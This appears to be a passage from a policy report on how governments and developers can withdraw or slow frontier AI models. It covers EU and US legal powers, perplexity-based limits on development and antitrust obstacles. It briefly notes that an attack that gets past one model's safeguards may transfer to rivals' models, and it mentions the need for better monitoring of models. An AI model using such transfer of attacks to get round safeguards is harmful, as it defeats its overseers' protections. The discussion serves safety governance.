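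The argument over Fable 5 shows how this could happen. Anthropic defended the model by showing that competitors' models could find the same software flaws. If the government had accepted that evidence but still considered the ability too dangerous, it would have had to suspend those models too to be consistent. Competing models can also share weaknesses, because developers train them on similar text with similar methods. An attack that gets past one company's safeguards may need only small changes to get past another's.

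A good fallback therefore differs from the main model in the respect that might cause trouble:

| Fallback | One supplier cuts the customer off | An order covers all the strongest US hosted models | A flaw affects all language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same supplier | Fails | Probably works | May fail |
| Comparable US model from another supplier | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Open model on the customer's own machines | Works | Works, unless the order also bans its use | May fail |
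| Ordinary software or people | Works | Works | Works |

The less capable fallbacks are the most reliable, which is a problem for a company that bought a frontier model because nothing weaker could do the job. The company can still use these fallbacks to keep its most important services running.

### What governments can order

The European Union has the most explicit power to force a withdrawal. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and Article 93 lets it require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one. The Act defines withdrawal of an AI system as stopping further supply, and recall as getting the system back or disabling it for people who already have it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

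The Commission may evaluate a model and negotiate with the provider before it acts. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond, although the Commission can skip this in urgent cases. So an ordinary withdrawal would take weeks at least. The Commission doesn't appear to have ordered one yet.

Models that were on the European market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the Act. This extra time makes little difference for hosted frontier models, since customers replace them within months. It matters more for older open models such as DeepSeek's R1, which people will probably still be running in 2027, although a recall couldn't reach private copies.

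The United States has acted much faster with a law written for another purpose. Its export controls can cover a foreigner who uses controlled technology inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. In June, an order under these controls took Fable 5 offline within hours. If developers now build the nationality checks that Greenberg Traurig says companies may need, a similar order could leave American customers unaffected. The government would then find it easier to issue one, and foreign customers would have more reason to keep a substitute ready.

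American state laws on frontier AI mostly require disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to promptly shut down every copy they controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

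| Law | What it allows | Speed | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | Usually weeks or longer, faster if urgent | None known |
| EU privacy law | A ban on processing personal data | Can take effect at once | Italy's order against ChatGPT, 2023 |
| US export controls | A ban on foreigners' access without approval | Hours | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
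| California's SB 53 | Reports of serious incidents; no general recall power | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Reports of serious incidents; no general recall power | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer and competition law, can also seek the deletion of a model. In 2021 it settled a case with the photo company Everalbum, which had to delete facial-recognition models it had built from customers' pictures. The FTC must show in such cases that a company broke consumer law, so they are poorly suited to a sudden danger.

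### Proposals to slow everyone together

Withdrawal is easiest before anyone depends on a model, and several proposals would move the decision to that stage. In his November 30 essay, Amodei outlined a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a link between the pace of development and the state of safety.

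The speed limit is a longer, compulsory version of the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying. It would last 60 to 90 days, and Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend it. Researchers would have time to study the model before its faults could affect its successor. But the wait by itself wouldn't stop the developer from selling the model, so customers could build on it in the meantime.

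The power to block a model is more relevant to withdrawal. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government bodies or licensed outsiders would carry out the compulsory tests. The law could then block the training or use of a model whose abilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in its safeguards. Developers would all follow the same rule instead of each relying on its own judgement about its rivals.

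OpenAI's Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits themselves. He proposes basing them on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI reports its logarithm, and a lower score is better. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model gave the correct token a probability of about 37 percent on (geometric) average, and 0.76 means about 47 percent.

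Developers would promise not to pass a first limit until they reached a stated safety milestone, such as a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning. Further limits would follow, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki expects important new abilities at scores of 0.68 to 0.70, but Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that this range is a forecast, not the limit he wants.

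A limit based on perplexity alone would miss some gains in capability. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and from reasoning, which perplexity doesn't capture. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and would combine perplexity with other measurements. Neither his post nor TechCrunch's report on it mentions any other developer agreeing to the idea.

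### Where competition law gets in the way

A developer may slow down on its own, but an agreement among competitors to slow down together could break the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat an agreement as illegal, whatever its motive, if its only purpose is to restrict output. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint promise to develop more slowly is therefore much riskier than a joint safety project in which each company sets its own schedule.

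A safety motive may do little to protect an agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the ruling may prevent agencies from excusing a loss of competition on safety grounds. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagrees. He thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*.

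Sharing warnings is legally much safer than agreeing to pause. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally exchange technical information about cyber threats. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Stanley Woodward, referred to that policy when he invited AI companies to bring him their concerns, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme for coordinated pausing, a developer could probably tell its rivals that its model had failed a test, but an agreement that they all stop work until some later date would be risky.

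Even a weak legal case can discourage cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the mere possibility of an investigation may be enough, and proposes legal safe harbours and clearer guidance. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. Guidance binds only the agencies, so private plaintiffs can still sue. One such suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, was filed on September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. It accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow development (Hetzscholdt (2026), in *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*).

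Competition law can also protect safety. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. AI companies that agreed to cap their safety measures might face a similar charge.

A law that imposes the same wait on every developer avoids most of this trouble, because the companies aren't making an agreement with each other. American courts also generally protect companies that lobby together for a law. Amodei's waiting period therefore has a practical advantage over Pachocki's voluntary limits.

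### Objections to laws on pace

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", as Mondaq reports. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* makes a similar complaint about the voluntary White House accord of September. Its signatories already had the four layers of control it recommends, while newcomers would have to build them if Congress made them compulsory. The objection is fair when applied to expensive paperwork required of everyone, but weaker against a waiting period, which would cover only the most advanced models and so slow the leaders more than the companies behind them. California's law also reduces the problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

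Others worry more about the government. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but said nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off (Freedom Bunker). His objection is hard to dismiss after the events of 2026, when the administration that suspended Fable 5 without explaining its evidence in detail had blacklisted Anthropic four months earlier in a dispute over contract terms. Requiring written reasons, a quick appeal to a court and an expiry date for emergency orders would limit this danger and make mistaken orders easier to reverse.

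Some critics think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of Amodei's plan but doubts that required reports and audits would constrain companies much, since companies can follow a rule's wording and ignore its purpose. An agency with the power to block a model could constrain them more, but only if it had enough experts to judge the evidence and was willing to use that power.

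Rivals abroad would not have to obey an American law. So in The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with tighter limits on China's access to chips, data centres and American models. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. A 90-day wait equals a quarter to a half of that, but it would reduce the lead by less in practice, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime.

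Export controls might preserve the lead, but they wouldn't make a Chinese developer withdraw a dangerous model. That would take an agreement between governments and a way to check that each side keeps to it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. But training runs and copies of a model are much harder to count than missiles.
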